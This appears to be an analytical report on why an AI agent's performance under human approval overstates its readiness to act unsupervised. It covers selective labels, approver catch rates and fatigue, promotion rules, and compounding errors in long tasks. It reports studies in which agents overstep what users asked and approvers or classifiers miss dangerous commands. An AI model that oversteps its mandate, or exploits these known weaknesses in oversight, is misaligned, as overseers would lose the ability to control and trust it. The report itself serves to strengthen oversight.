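# Why AI agent performance under human approval overstates readiness for unsupervised action

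## How an approval stage works and what it is supposed to show

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses software tools to pursue a task, with actions such as looking up an order, writing to a database, sending an email or paying out money. Many organisations start a new agent in an approval stage, during which a person, called the approver, accepts, edits or rejects each proposed action before it can take effect. If the results look good, the organisation may promote the agent, which means letting it carry out a class of actions, such as small refunds, without prior approval.

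OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives the usual reasoning for an approval stage, which is that sensitive, irreversible or costly actions, such as large refunds, should trigger human oversight "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly says that developers should use data on an agent's demonstrated performance to decide when to relax approval requirements. They relax them partly because people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) lists five roles for the user, in order of increasing agent autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Letting an agent act without approval changes the user's role from approver to observer.

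Human checking of some kind is common. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) collected survey answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of these, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. Intervening every ten steps is looser than approving every action, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating their figures as fixed estimates of prevalence. Approval can disappear without any formal decision. New users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code switch off approval entirely in about 20% of sessions, and users grant more freedom as they gain experience, according to an Anthropic study reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

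Promoting an agent to unsupervised action removes its human approvers, so the evidence for promotion should be about the agent alone. In practice, the evidence is the approval record, which is the log of proposals, approvals, edits, rejections and outcomes from the approval stage. That record reflects the agent and its approvers together. Jarmak (2026) makes this point in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, saying that a series of decisions by a single reviewer measures the "reviewer-system pair" as much as the system.

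### One refund request, from arrival to log

Suppose a retailer receives 10,000 refund requests a month. Of these, 8,000 are easy, such as a request for an item bought last week that arrived broken, with a photo showing the damage. The other 2,000 are hard because they involve disputed deliveries, partly used subscriptions or possible fraud. Staff handle 1,800 of the hard requests themselves, so the agent gets 8,200 requests, of which only 200 are hard. Working alone, the agent would mishandle 1% of the easy requests and 15% of the hard ones. The retailer does not know these error rates and wants to decide, using only its approval record, whether the agent can handle all refunds without approval.

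The figures are invented, but handling refunds is an ordinary use for an agent. OpenAI's guide lists refund approval among the workflows that suit an agent, and Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) lists automated refunds within limits as a task for agents that act first and notify people afterwards.

Suppose a customer wants 240 dollars back for a leaking coffee machine. Before the agent does anything, a person or a rule has already assigned it the case. A clerk may skim the inbox and choose which cases the agent gets, or a rule may send anything with the word "fraud" to a person and the rest to the agent.

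The agent reads the order history and the refund policy and proposes a call to the payment tool, with an amount and a card. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation for a widely used toolkit for building agents, describes how the software handles such a call. The program checks each proposed call against a policy that lists which tools need review. If the tool is listed, the program saves its state and waits for a person to approve the call, edit its arguments, or reject it with feedback to the agent. If the tool is meant to ask a person something, the person can also answer directly in place of the tool.

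Organisations differ in what they show the approver. The cloud provider AWS, in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, recommends showing a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of the run. It also recommends automatically filtering out proposals that break a stated policy and sending people only the ambiguous ones, so approvers in such a system don't see the agent's crudest mistakes.

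Requiring approval does not establish how carefully the approver reviews each action. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft on how banks might document their agents, defines a tier called T2 in which a person approves every material action. To qualify, a deployment needs a log showing that people take time over approvals, sometimes edit and sometimes reject; a configuration setting is not enough. If the log shows reflexive acceptance, the deployment counts as T3, the tier for agents that handle the whole task and call a person only when they are uncertain or meet a defined hazard.

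Suppose the approver accepts the agent's proposal and the payment goes out. If the amount was wrong, the customer writes again, and a clerk pays the difference, apologises and corrects the ledger. That clerk may work in another department and open a new ticket that isn't linked to the agent's proposal.

AWS asks for the log to record the reviewer's identity, the rationale and a timestamp, which is enough to show an auditor who approved what. It does not list the later outcome. Jarmak asks for more: the proposed action, the degree of autonomy in force, the decision, any human modification, the observed outcome, and evidence of later reversals or incidents. If a failure comes to light after the review window and nobody links it to the original decision, the case still counts as a success.

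When a reviewer edits a call in LangChain's software, the agent's message still contains the original call, and the software adds a note for the model that a different call ran. An analyst who pairs the agent's messages with the final outcomes would credit the agent with an action that a person wrote. Jarmak therefore separates the approval rate (approved proposals divided by reviewed proposals) from the unmodified approval rate, which counts only the proposals that people approved without changes. In her example, a reviewer approves every database query, but only after correcting its time window or target. The approval rate is 100%, but the agent would make the same error every time if it ran alone.

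### What the decision needs and what the record holds

A promotion decision needs to know how the agent would do by itself on the work it will receive. Write X for a future case, a(X) for the action the agent would take with nobody involved, and L for the loss that follows, including the cost of putting things right. The quantity needed is

R_alone = E[ L(X, a(X)) ], averaged over all future cases.

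If the loss L is 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the standalone error rate, the share of cases the agent would get wrong if nobody checked, corrected or selected its work. This rate counts a wrong refund of 20 dollars the same as a wrong refund of 2,000 dollars, so the version that weights errors by their losses matters too.

The approval record yields something else:

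R_record = E[ L′(X, a′(X)) | staff gave X to the agent, and an approver let the action through ].

Here a′ is the action that ran, after any edits, and L′ is the part of the loss that the log recorded. Only the symbol X is unchanged, and it now ranges over a selected set of cases. The two quantities are sure to agree only if staff pass along every case, approvers let every action through unedited, the log captures the whole loss, and future cases resemble past ones. An approval stage that works as intended breaks at least one of these conditions.

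People change the record at several points:

- Staff choose which requests the agent gets, and with them the case mix, meaning the proportions of easy, hard and unusual cases in its work.
- Approvers stop wrong proposals, which leaves selective labels: data that show an outcome only for the cases a human decision let through.
- During a longer task, people correct an early step, and the agent continues from a better position than it would have reached alone.
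- Staff repair wrong actions afterwards, often at a cost that nobody charges to the agent.
- Because a person looks at every action anyway, the agent rarely has to show good judgement about escalation, its own decision to stop and hand a case to a person.
- The pace of human review limits how many actions run in an hour, and so how far a repeated mistake can spread before someone notices.

Approvers can also make the agent's record look worse than it should, by rejecting a correct refund or spoiling one with an edit. The size of the net effect depends heavily on the catch rate, which is the share of the agent's wrong proposals that approvers stop or correct. Most organisations have never measured their catch rate.

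An organisation can get closer to R_alone with a shadow run or an unsupervised holdout. In a shadow run, it runs the agent on a real case and records what the agent would have done, without letting it act. In an unsupervised holdout, the agent acts without approval on a randomly chosen set of cases, and the organisation measures the outcomes. Both have drawbacks, and published promotion rules tend to rely on the approval record alone.

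### A promotion rule in full

Weber and Taneja (2026) set out one of the more explicit rules in *The Digital Apprentice*. In the framework of Pheo, the company where they work, an agent learns a professional's methods by observation and earns autonomy one skill at a time. Each skill is in one of four states. At Pre-L0 the agent only observes. At L0 it drafts in isolation, and a supervisor reviews every output. At L1 its outputs are meant to be executed, but a person must approve each one before it has any external effect. At L2 it carries out the skill independently under continuous monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions. The move from L1 to L2 is promotion in the sense used here.

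The rule divides the agent's work on a skill into non-overlapping windows of N consecutive outputs. For each output x, c(x) is 1 if the output required a human correction and 0 if it did not. The correction rate in a window W is the average:

ρ(W) = (1/|W|) × Σ c(x), summed over all outputs x in W.

An agent moves up from L0 to L1, or from L1 to L2, when all of the following hold for the current window W_t:

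- C1, net improvement: ρ(W_t) < ρ(W_t−k), with k = 3, so the correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- C2, low residual correction: ρ(W_t) ≤ τ_corr, a fixed ceiling.
- Q1, the scorer gate: if a validated automatic quality scorer exists, at least a proportion p of the outputs in the window reach its acceptability threshold. Without such a scorer, this condition drops out.
- H_auth = 1: a person has explicitly authorised the promotion.

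The system automatically demotes a skill when the correction rate rises above a set limit or when the agent's inputs differ too much from those it has seen before. For the skill to move back up, the agent must meet every condition again and receive a new authorisation.

This rule is careful by the standards of the field because it treats each skill separately, requires a named act of authorisation and makes autonomy easier to lose than to gain. The problem is that c(x) is defined in terms of outputs that *required* correction, but the log records only the corrections that somebody made. If we ignore needless corrections, ρ is the agent's error rate on the cases it received multiplied by the catch rate, so it falls when either rate falls.

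Weber and Taneja themselves warn that a low correction rate can mean either a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped checking carefully, which human factors research calls automation complacency. If an agent is wrong in 10% of its outputs and reviewers at first catch 80% of those errors, the correction rate ρ is 8%. If the reviewers are bored three windows later and catch only 20%, ρ falls to 2%. With a ceiling of 5%, C1 and C2 both hold, although the agent has not improved and the number of wrong outputs that slip through has risen from 2 in 100 to 8 in 100. C1 even favours this case over that of a steady, excellent agent. Taken literally, C1 fails an agent with no corrections in either window, because its correction rate has not fallen.

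A good scorer or a sceptical manager might block the promotion. Checking outcomes would also block it, because inattentive approvers let wrong actions take effect, and customers can then complain about them. Jarmak recommends reading unmodified approvals together with rollbacks, since a rise in both argues against promotion. The gate in *The Digital Apprentice* has no term for outcomes as such or for the reviewer's attention. Weber and Taneja do say that they monitor attention, and they recommend periodic seeded checks, in which someone plants known errors to see whether the reviewer finds them.

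The same weakness affects demotion. At L2 a person intervenes only for exceptions, so corrections become scarce whether or not the agent is doing well, and a trigger based on a rising correction rate has less data to use. Detecting problems then depends mostly on automatic monitoring. The published pilot does not show how well any of this works. It used 40 to 60 prompts per arm and a second language model as judge, and it measured the quality of drafts before a person had validated them. It did not test whether agents that pass the gate perform well alone.

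Other rules are simpler and use the same kind of number. The Cloud Security Alliance framework requires four weeks with more than 95% of recommendations accepted before an agent may act without prior approval, along with a security review, evidence of business value, a clean incident record and sign-off. The framework describes the 95% as an acceptance rate in its description of the levels, but as accuracy in its table of promotion criteria. An approver who accepts everything will produce a high acceptance rate however accurate the recommendations are. Hsu and colleagues would want to know how long the approvals took and how often anyone edited or rejected a proposal, because a log of near-universal acceptance may mean that the agent has been running without effective approval for some time.

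There is also little evidence for the 95% cutoff. Jarmak traces a similar one, roughly 95% unmodified approvals, to a practitioner's article that reports no measurement to support it. She proposes that a team first state the smallest rise in failures that would make promotion unacceptable, then calculate how many cases it needs to detect that rise. For rare and serious failures, that may be more cases than the deployment will ever see. In that situation, she argues, the agent's own record cannot justify promotion, however clean it is.

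## Errors that approvers stop leave no outcome in the record

When a judge refuses bail, the defendant stays in jail, and nobody learns whether that person would have come back for trial. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) met this gap in *The Selective Labels Problem* when they asked whether an algorithm could predict who would fail to return better than judges do. Court data show an outcome only for defendants whom judges released, and judges release the people they consider safe. An algorithm that does well on those data has done so on a sample from which judges had already removed the people they considered riskiest.

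De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) put the difference in symbols in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. Y is the outcome, X is the recorded facts of a case, and D = 1 is a human decision that allows the outcome to appear. A model that learns from the observed outcomes estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance of failure among people a judge chose to release, when the question was about P(Y | X), the chance among everyone. Banks have the same gap for loans they refused, as do employers for applicants they never hired.

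An approval stage produces selective labels, meaning that outcomes are recorded only for the actions approvers allow. If a clerk rejects the agent's refund for a leaking coffee machine, no money moves, no customer complains about the amount, and the log shows no outcome. The recorded outcomes therefore leave out the mistakes that approvers can spot most easily.

An agent's rejected proposal can still be inspected, whereas in the bail example a jailed defendant's conduct on release never happened. For a refund, the log holds the amount, the card and usually the evidence the agent used, so a second clerk can check the proposal against the refund policy and often settle whether it was right. Only the consequences are missing. That may not matter much for a refund, but it matters more for a proposal to delete a folder, since nobody may know whether another copy existed. The problem is harder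 in medicine when treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery doctors can observe. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) scores models in the usual way for patients whose outcome is certain, and against expert guesses about what would have happened to the others.

### How rejections lower the error rate among approved actions

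Let e be the standalone error rate, c the catch rate, and f the false-rejection rate, which is the share of correct proposals that approvers reject. An edited proposal counts as stopped because the agent's own version never ran.

Of all the agent's proposals, a fraction e is wrong. Approvers let through 1 − c of those, so wrong approved actions make up e(1 − c) of all proposals. Correct approved actions make up (1 − e)(1 − f). The error rate among approved actions is therefore

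e_approved = e(1 − c) / [ e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f) ].

With e = 5%, c = 80% and f = 2%, the numerator is 0.010 and the denominator 0.941, which gives about 1.1%. An agent that would be wrong once in 20 actions appears to be wrong about once in 94.

The formula is easier to read in odds:

e_approved / (1 − e_approved) = [ e / (1 − e) ] × [ (1 − c) / (1 − f) ].

The last factor depends only on the approvers. In the example it is 0.20/0.98, so approval cuts the odds of an error to about a fifth. If approvers rejected proposals at random, c would equal f and the error rate among approved actions would equal the agent's true error rate. If they rejected good proposals more often than bad ones, the agent would look worse than it is.

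The retailer's agent handles 8,200 refund requests a month and gets 110 of them wrong (80 easy ones and 30 hard ones), a standalone error rate of 1.3%. If its approvers catch 80% of errors and never reject a correct refund, they stop 88 wrong proposals and approve the other 8,112, of which 22 are wrong. The error rate among approved refunds is then 0.27%, about a fifth of the standalone rate.

The retailer cannot work backwards from the 88 rejections because it does not know the catch rate. Every row below has 88 rejections and 8,112 approvals.

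| Catch rate | Wrong proposals | Wrong refunds let through | Standalone error rate | Error rate among approved refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88 | 0 | 1.1% | 0% |
| 80% | 110 | 22 | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 176 | 88 | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 880 | 792 | 10.7% | 9.8% |

Later outcomes can separate the rows only if somebody traces the trouble back to the agent's proposals, though 792 wrong refunds should cause more trouble than 22. If staff link one in 36 of the bottom row's wrong refunds to the agent, that row also shows 22 known errors, and its log matches the 80% row's log in every count.

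### How carefully people approve agent actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. Anthropic's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives 97%. Users of the same agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes before starting work, so they evidently read some requests more critically than others.

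An approval rate doesn't measure how attentive approvers are, because it also depends on the agent, as does the correction rate in Weber and Taneja's rule. A 3% rejection rate could come from an agent that is wrong 3% of the time and has perfect approvers, or from one that is wrong 22% of the time and has approvers who catch about one error in seven. Anthropic notes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The prompts also don't cover every command, because by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets at least some shell commands skip the prompt.

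Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which proposals are bad. For the later post, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

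These testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose if a test environment broke, so developers guarding a live database may well do better. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change. Its post announces that an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands, will replace manual approval by default. Low stakes alone don't easily explain the drop over a session, since the stakes were as low at the first prompt as at the fiftieth.

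*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study with more realistic mistakes, in which 36 programmers each used a coding agent on six small Python tasks. On two tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect that violated a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking approvers how sure they were would have exposed few of the misses.

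The catch rate varied widely. It rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen the results of their earlier work. It ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, and from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These samples are small, but vigilance may fade quickly after a failure, and an agent good enough to be considered for unsupervised action gives its approvers long runs of correct work.

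*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured both kinds of approver error. In one arm of the study, 34 people without a software background approved or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They approved 96 of the 238 overstepping actions, so they caught about 60%. They allowed 94.1% of the required actions, so the false-rejection rate was about 6%. At these rates, approval cuts the odds of an error by a bit more than half. Catch rates varied widely by action. People stopped 79% of attempts to post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% of unrequested calls to the airport. Some may have approved the call because they thought it was a good idea, so not every approval of an overstepping action was necessarily a lapse.

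When participants first wrote standing rules for different kinds of action, they mostly chose "ask me". They then approved 67% of the overstepping actions referred to them, compared with 40% in the arm where every action needed approval. Yan cautions that the rules determined which actions people saw. Even so, it would be unsafe to apply a catch rate measured in one interface to another.

Evidence from ordinary use suggests that fatigue and poor information weaken human review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that permission systems should account for the possibility that repeated approval reflects fatigue rather than preference. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents in which agents mishandled files. In 80 of those 105, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the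 prompt did not make the command's effect clear. Incident reports contain only failures, so these counts cannot show what share of errors users catch.

People can also supervise well. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied agents that operate websites by clicking and typing, and website designs meant to trick visitors, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the trick when supervising an agent. They often avoided it by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which raises the catch rate and probably the false-rejection rate too.

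When approvers are careful, they filter out the agent's errors, so the outcomes of approved actions make the agent look more reliable than it is. When approvers are careless, they reject little, so the outcomes of approved actions are close to what the agent would produce alone, provided that somebody measures them. In that case the misleading figures are the low counts of rejections and corrections, which the promotion rules described earlier depend on.

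Replacing the person with a classifier does not remove the selection. In its earlier post, Anthropic reports that the classifier behind auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Anthropic collected those cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Oversteps that nobody noticed could not enter the test set, so selective labels affect the 17% figure too.

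### Using approvers who differ

A different approver might have accepted a rejected proposal. Several statistical methods use such differences between approvers, and all of them rely on cases being assigned to approvers at random.

Contraction, the method of Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses the most lenient decision-maker, whose decisions leave the fewest outcomes missing. Suppose the retailer wants to let the agent act without approval on the 90% of refunds about which it is most confident. The steps are as follows:

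1. Find the approver with the highest approval rate. Say she received 1,000 proposals at random and approved 980.
2. Rank those 980 by the agent's confidence and set aside the 80 least confident, which leaves 900.
3. Count the wrong refunds among the 900. If there are five, the estimate is five wrong refunds per 1,000 requests.

The estimate assumes that the new rule would also have held back the 20 proposals she rejected. If the agent was highly confident in some of them, the rule would have let them run, and they may be the worst errors in the batch. Contraction also cannot estimate performance at approval rates above the most lenient approver's. It can therefore support a decision to let the agent do part of the work unsupervised, but it cannot estimate how the agent would perform if every proposal took effect.

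Extrapolation is an attempt to estimate e, the share of all proposals that are wrong. An analyst plots each approver's share of proposals that were wrong and got through against that approver's approval rate, then draws a line through the points and extends it to an approval rate of 100%. At that rate nobody stops anything, so the height of the line should equal e.

Approvers differ in skill as well as strictness. The table shows two pairs of approvers. Each approver receives 100 proposals from an agent that gets 3% wrong.

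| Approver | Wrong proposals stopped | Correct proposals rejected | Approved | Wrong actions let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 2 | 96 | 1 |
| Lenient | 1 | 1 | 98 | 2 |
| Careless | 1 | 3 | 96 | 2 |
| Careful | 2 | 0 | 98 | 1 |

For the strict and the lenient approver, wrong actions rise by one for every two additional approvals, and the line reaches the correct figure of 3% at full approval. For the careless and the careful approver, the line slopes downward and reaches 0% at full approval, so the retailer would conclude that the agent never errs.

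Research that compares harsh and lenient judges relies on the closely related assumption that each person's chance of detention rises, on the whole, with the harshness of the judge. Mungan (2026), in *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design*, proves that this assumption fails when judges differ in how well they read the evidence, the evidence is equally informative in both directions, and no judge leans strongly towards one verdict. Such failures happen in practice. In work on radiologists that Mungan cites, those who wrongly diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed it more often. Researchers can rarely check whether the assumption holds, because each case usually has only one judge.

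Approvers probably lean strongly towards approval, and under Mungan's result the assumption can still hold when leanings are strong. But the leanings have to differ between approvers by enough to outweigh the differences in skill. That is doubtful for code, given the gap that Dissanayake and colleagues found between beginners and advanced programmers.

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat contraction as a heuristic and work out what would identify the error rate exactly. In their framework, the assigned decision-maker Z must affect the chance of approval, be unrelated to the true label once recorded facts are taken into account, and influence the observed outcome only through the decision. These conditions alone are not enough. Exact identification also requires that the effect of Z on approval be unrelated to the chance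 that the proposal is wrong, among proposals that look the same in the log. If all of this holds, and Y = 1 marks a wrong action, then

P(wrong | X) = Cov(DY, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X).

With two approvers, this is the difference in wrong actions let through divided by the difference in approvals. For the strict and the lenient approver, it gives an error rate of 50% for an agent that is wrong 3% of the time. The formula calculates the error rate of the proposals on which the two disagree and assigns it to all proposals. Approvers disagree mostly about suspicious proposals, so the extra condition will almost certainly fail in an approval queue. Chen and colleagues themselves regard it as overly strong.

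### Bounds when approvers know more than the log

An approver may remember that the customer returned a different coffee machine last month. If the log lacks that fact, no adjustment for logged facts can correct for it. The retailer can still calculate a range for the agent's standalone error rate if it knows the outcome of every approved refund. At least 22 proposals were wrong, because approvers let 22 wrong refunds through. If all 88 rejections were right, the total is 110. The standalone error rate on these requests is therefore between 0.27% and 1.34%.

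The width of that interval equals the rejection rate, so a queue with few rejections gives a narrow interval, at least in absolute terms. If the retailer can tolerate 2% wrong refunds, the upper end is already low enough for this case mix, whatever the approvers knew. If it can tolerate only 0.5%, it needs to know more about the rejected proposals. These are still in the log, and a clerk can review 88 of them in a day or two. If wrong refunds among the approved ones go unnoticed, even the upper end is too low.

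Randomly assigning cases to several approvers narrows the interval, because each approver yields an interval and the true rate must lie in all of them. The strict and lenient approvers give 1% to 5% and 2% to 4%, so the rate is between 2% and 4%. The careless and careful approvers give 2% to 6% and 1% to 3%, so the rate is between 2% and 3%. Both results contain the true rate of 3%, even for the pair whose extrapolated line went to zero. Chen and colleagues derive the tightest bounds of this kind for cases with given recorded facts.

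Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, extend the approach from one algorithm's error rate to comparisons between algorithms on accuracy and on fairness to two groups of people. If they assume nothing about how the outcomes went missing, the data only narrow the frontier, meaning the best achievable trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, to a region. But if the data rule out that the current algorithm is on the frontier, Liu and colleagues can construct another that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. An organisation might likewise be able to rank two agents without knowing either one's exact error rate.

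An exact answer requires two further assumptions. The first is that, among cases with the same recorded attributes, whether an outcome is observed is unrelated to the outcome itself. The second, called overlap, is that every kind of case has a real chance of being observed. An analyst can then weight the observed cases. If approvers accept only a quarter of a certain kind of proposal, each accepted one counts four times.

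### Where an approval queue breaks the assumptions

Cases are rarely assigned to approvers at random unless someone designs the process that way. Large refunds go to a manager, disputes go to a specialist, and the night shift sees different customers from the day shift. A developer who uses a coding agent is normally its only approver, so there is nobody to compare with. If approvers tire as Anthropic's testers did, their strictness also changes during the day, and one person's morning and afternoon decisions may need to be analyzed separately.

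Approvers can affect outcomes in ways other than approving or rejecting an action, which the methods assume does not happen. An approver who phones the customer before approving a refund may prevent a complaint that the refund would otherwise have caused, and feedback on a rejection can change what the agent proposes next.

Overlap fails when a rule or a firm habit blocks a whole class of proposals. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. AWS recommends a filter for agents that has the same effect, removing proposals that breach a stated policy before any person sees them. Reweighting the approved cases can't correct for this, because none of them come from the blocked class.

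De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed filling such gaps with the experts' own verdicts. They train a model to predict the human decision, and when it gives a case less than, say, a 5% chance of passing, they record the experts' implied prediction as the outcome. They tried this on the first referrals of 47,305 children to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the later outcome is known only if a call worker opened an investigation. The method made little difference on the real data because workers turned few calls away that consistently. They also tried partly simulated data in which the workers were right by construction. There, a model trained only on investigated calls did badly on the calls that workers confidently turned away, and testing it on investigated calls alone did not reveal the problem.

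Outside a simulation, experts who agree may still be wrong. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) warns that experts can agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that observed data alone cannot show whether they do. Approvers who learned from the same manual will reject the same unusual but valid refund, and they will also approve the same wrong actions. In the task where participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed only 8% of the silent defects, more than nine in ten handed over faulty code. A reviewer who took their agreement as the correct answer would have marked the agent right. Rechecking rejected refunds cannot find these errors, because they are among the approved ones. They are found when an outcome exposes them or when someone already knows the right answer, as with errors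 planted on purpose.

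## Corrections during a task hide how errors compound

A refund takes one decision, but many tasks take dozens. Suppose the retailer's agent also handles complaints from customers who were charged for a subscription they had cancelled. Each complaint takes 30 steps, from finding the account to writing the final email. At step 4 of one complaint, the agent picks the wrong one of the customer's two subscriptions, and an approver corrects the subscription number. The agent works on the right subscription from then on, and the approver accepts everything else it proposes.

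According to the log, 29 of the 30 approvals were unmodified, or 97%, and the customer was satisfied. Working alone, the agent would probably have cancelled the wrong plan, refunded the wrong charge and written to the customer to confirm both. Jarmak's unmodified approval rate correctly counts step 4 as a failure, but it also counts the next 26 steps as successes, even though the agent had a sound starting point for them only because a person supplied it.

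### From the error rate of a step to the error rate of a task

Let p be the chance that the agent gets a step right when everything before it is right, and let n be the number of steps. Suppose for now that p is the same at every step, that steps are independent, and that any uncorrected error ruins the task. Alone, the agent has to get every step right:

S_alone = p^n.

In the approval stage, a step goes wrong only if the agent errs (chance 1 − p) and the approver misses the error (chance 1 − c, where c is the catch rate). If approvers fully repair what they catch and never spoil a correct step, then

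S_approval = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)]^n.

With p = 98%, n = 30 and c = 80%, the agent alone completes about 55% of tasks, and the agent with its approver completes about 89%. The difference grows quickly with the length of the task:

| Steps in the task | Agent alone | Agent with approver | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99.6% | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 82% | 96% | 14 points |
| 30 | 55% | 89% | 34 points |
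| 100 | 13% | 67% | 54 points |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the first formula to show that success falls below a chosen rate s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps, rounded up. For s = 50%, that is 35 steps for the agent alone and 173 with the approver, so an approver who catches four errors in five makes the agent look able to handle tasks about five times as long.

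The retailer sees the 89% completion rate on 30-step tasks, but not the share of errors that approvers catch. That rate implies that the agent alone would complete 79% of tasks if approvers catch half its errors, but only 29% if they catch 90% of them.

Counting the corrections helps tell these cases apart. An agent that reaches 89% success with approvers catching 90% of its errors would need about one correction per task, while one whose approvers catch half would need about one correction every eight tasks. If the retailer counts every correction and traces every failed task to the step that caused it, it can estimate p reasonably well.

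It would still know little about what the agent does after a mistake. In the example with an 80% catch rate, only about 6% of steps in the approval stage follow an uncorrected error, compared with about 24% if the agent worked alone. The 6% are also unrepresentative, because they follow the errors that approvers found hardest to see.

### Recovery, uneven cases and tired approvers

Agents can notice and repair their own mistakes. If an agent repairs a share r of the errors nobody else corrects, its chance of completing the task alone becomes [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]^n. With r = 50%, the agent's chance of completing the example task alone rises from 55% to 74%, and its chance with an approver rises from 89% to 94%, so the gap shrinks from 34 points to 20. An approver who steps in immediately prevents the agent from showing that it can recover. At step 6, the agent might have noticed that the subscription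 it had picked had no recent charges, and gone back. Some of the corrections in a log replace repairs the agent would have made anyway. The retailer could check for this by replaying the task without the correction.

Evidence on whether agents recover from their own errors is mixed and depends on the model. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports a preliminary test of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two benchmarks in which agents use tools over many turns. A stronger model, acting as judge, found explicit errors in 79% of runs on one benchmark and 96% on the other, and concluded that the agent recovered from them only inconsistently. Larger agents may do better, but *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they are especially bad at finding without outside feedback. An agent often gets such feedback,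 for instance when a tool returns an error message, but if it cancels the wrong subscription, the tool just confirms the cancellation.

The formula also treats every case as equally hard. Suppose the agent gets every step right in half the complaints and 96% of steps right in the other half. Its average is still 98%, and it still completes about 89% of tasks with an approver. But it would complete 65% of tasks alone instead of 55%, because its errors cluster in cases that would have failed anyway. Multiplying the average step success rate can therefore underestimate how many tasks the agent would complete alone.

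The catch rate may fall as a task goes on. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well language models judge the steps of other agents' runs. Their accuracy at finding the first wrong step was 11 to 22 percentage points lower on the longest quarter of the runs. People may behave differently, and an approver sees each step as it comes up, but a catch rate measured on short tasks still may not hold at step 28.

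### What imitation learning theory predicts

Researchers who train programs to copy experts studied a similar problem long before language-model agents. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a learner's actions change what it sees next. A program that learns to drive from an expert's recordings has mostly seen the middle of the road. Once it drifts towards the edge, it is in a situation its training hardly covered, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

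Suppose the learner errs with chance ε in the situations that the expert's driving produces. If errors had no after-effects, a task of T steps would bring Tε mistakes on average. But if one error can spoil every later step, there are T chances to go wrong and each can cost up to T steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the resulting bound as

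J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost of the task and each step costs at most 1. They note that some problems do produce this quadratic growth. In one example they cite, a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. With ε = 2% and T = 30, their formula gives about 6.5 mistakes when the learner has to use its own predictions. If someone supplies the correct previous item each time, as a perfect approver would, the learner makes only 0.6.

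Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The expert labels each situation the learner reached with the action an expert would have taken there.
4. The learner trains on all the data so far, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.

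Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost can then grow in proportion to T instead of T², provided that an expert who took over after a mistake could recover at limited cost. An approval stage lacks the second step. Under DAgger, the learner's wrong action takes effect and the expert only records the correct action, so the data include what happens after a mistake. An approver blocks the wrong action, so the situation it would have led to never arises.

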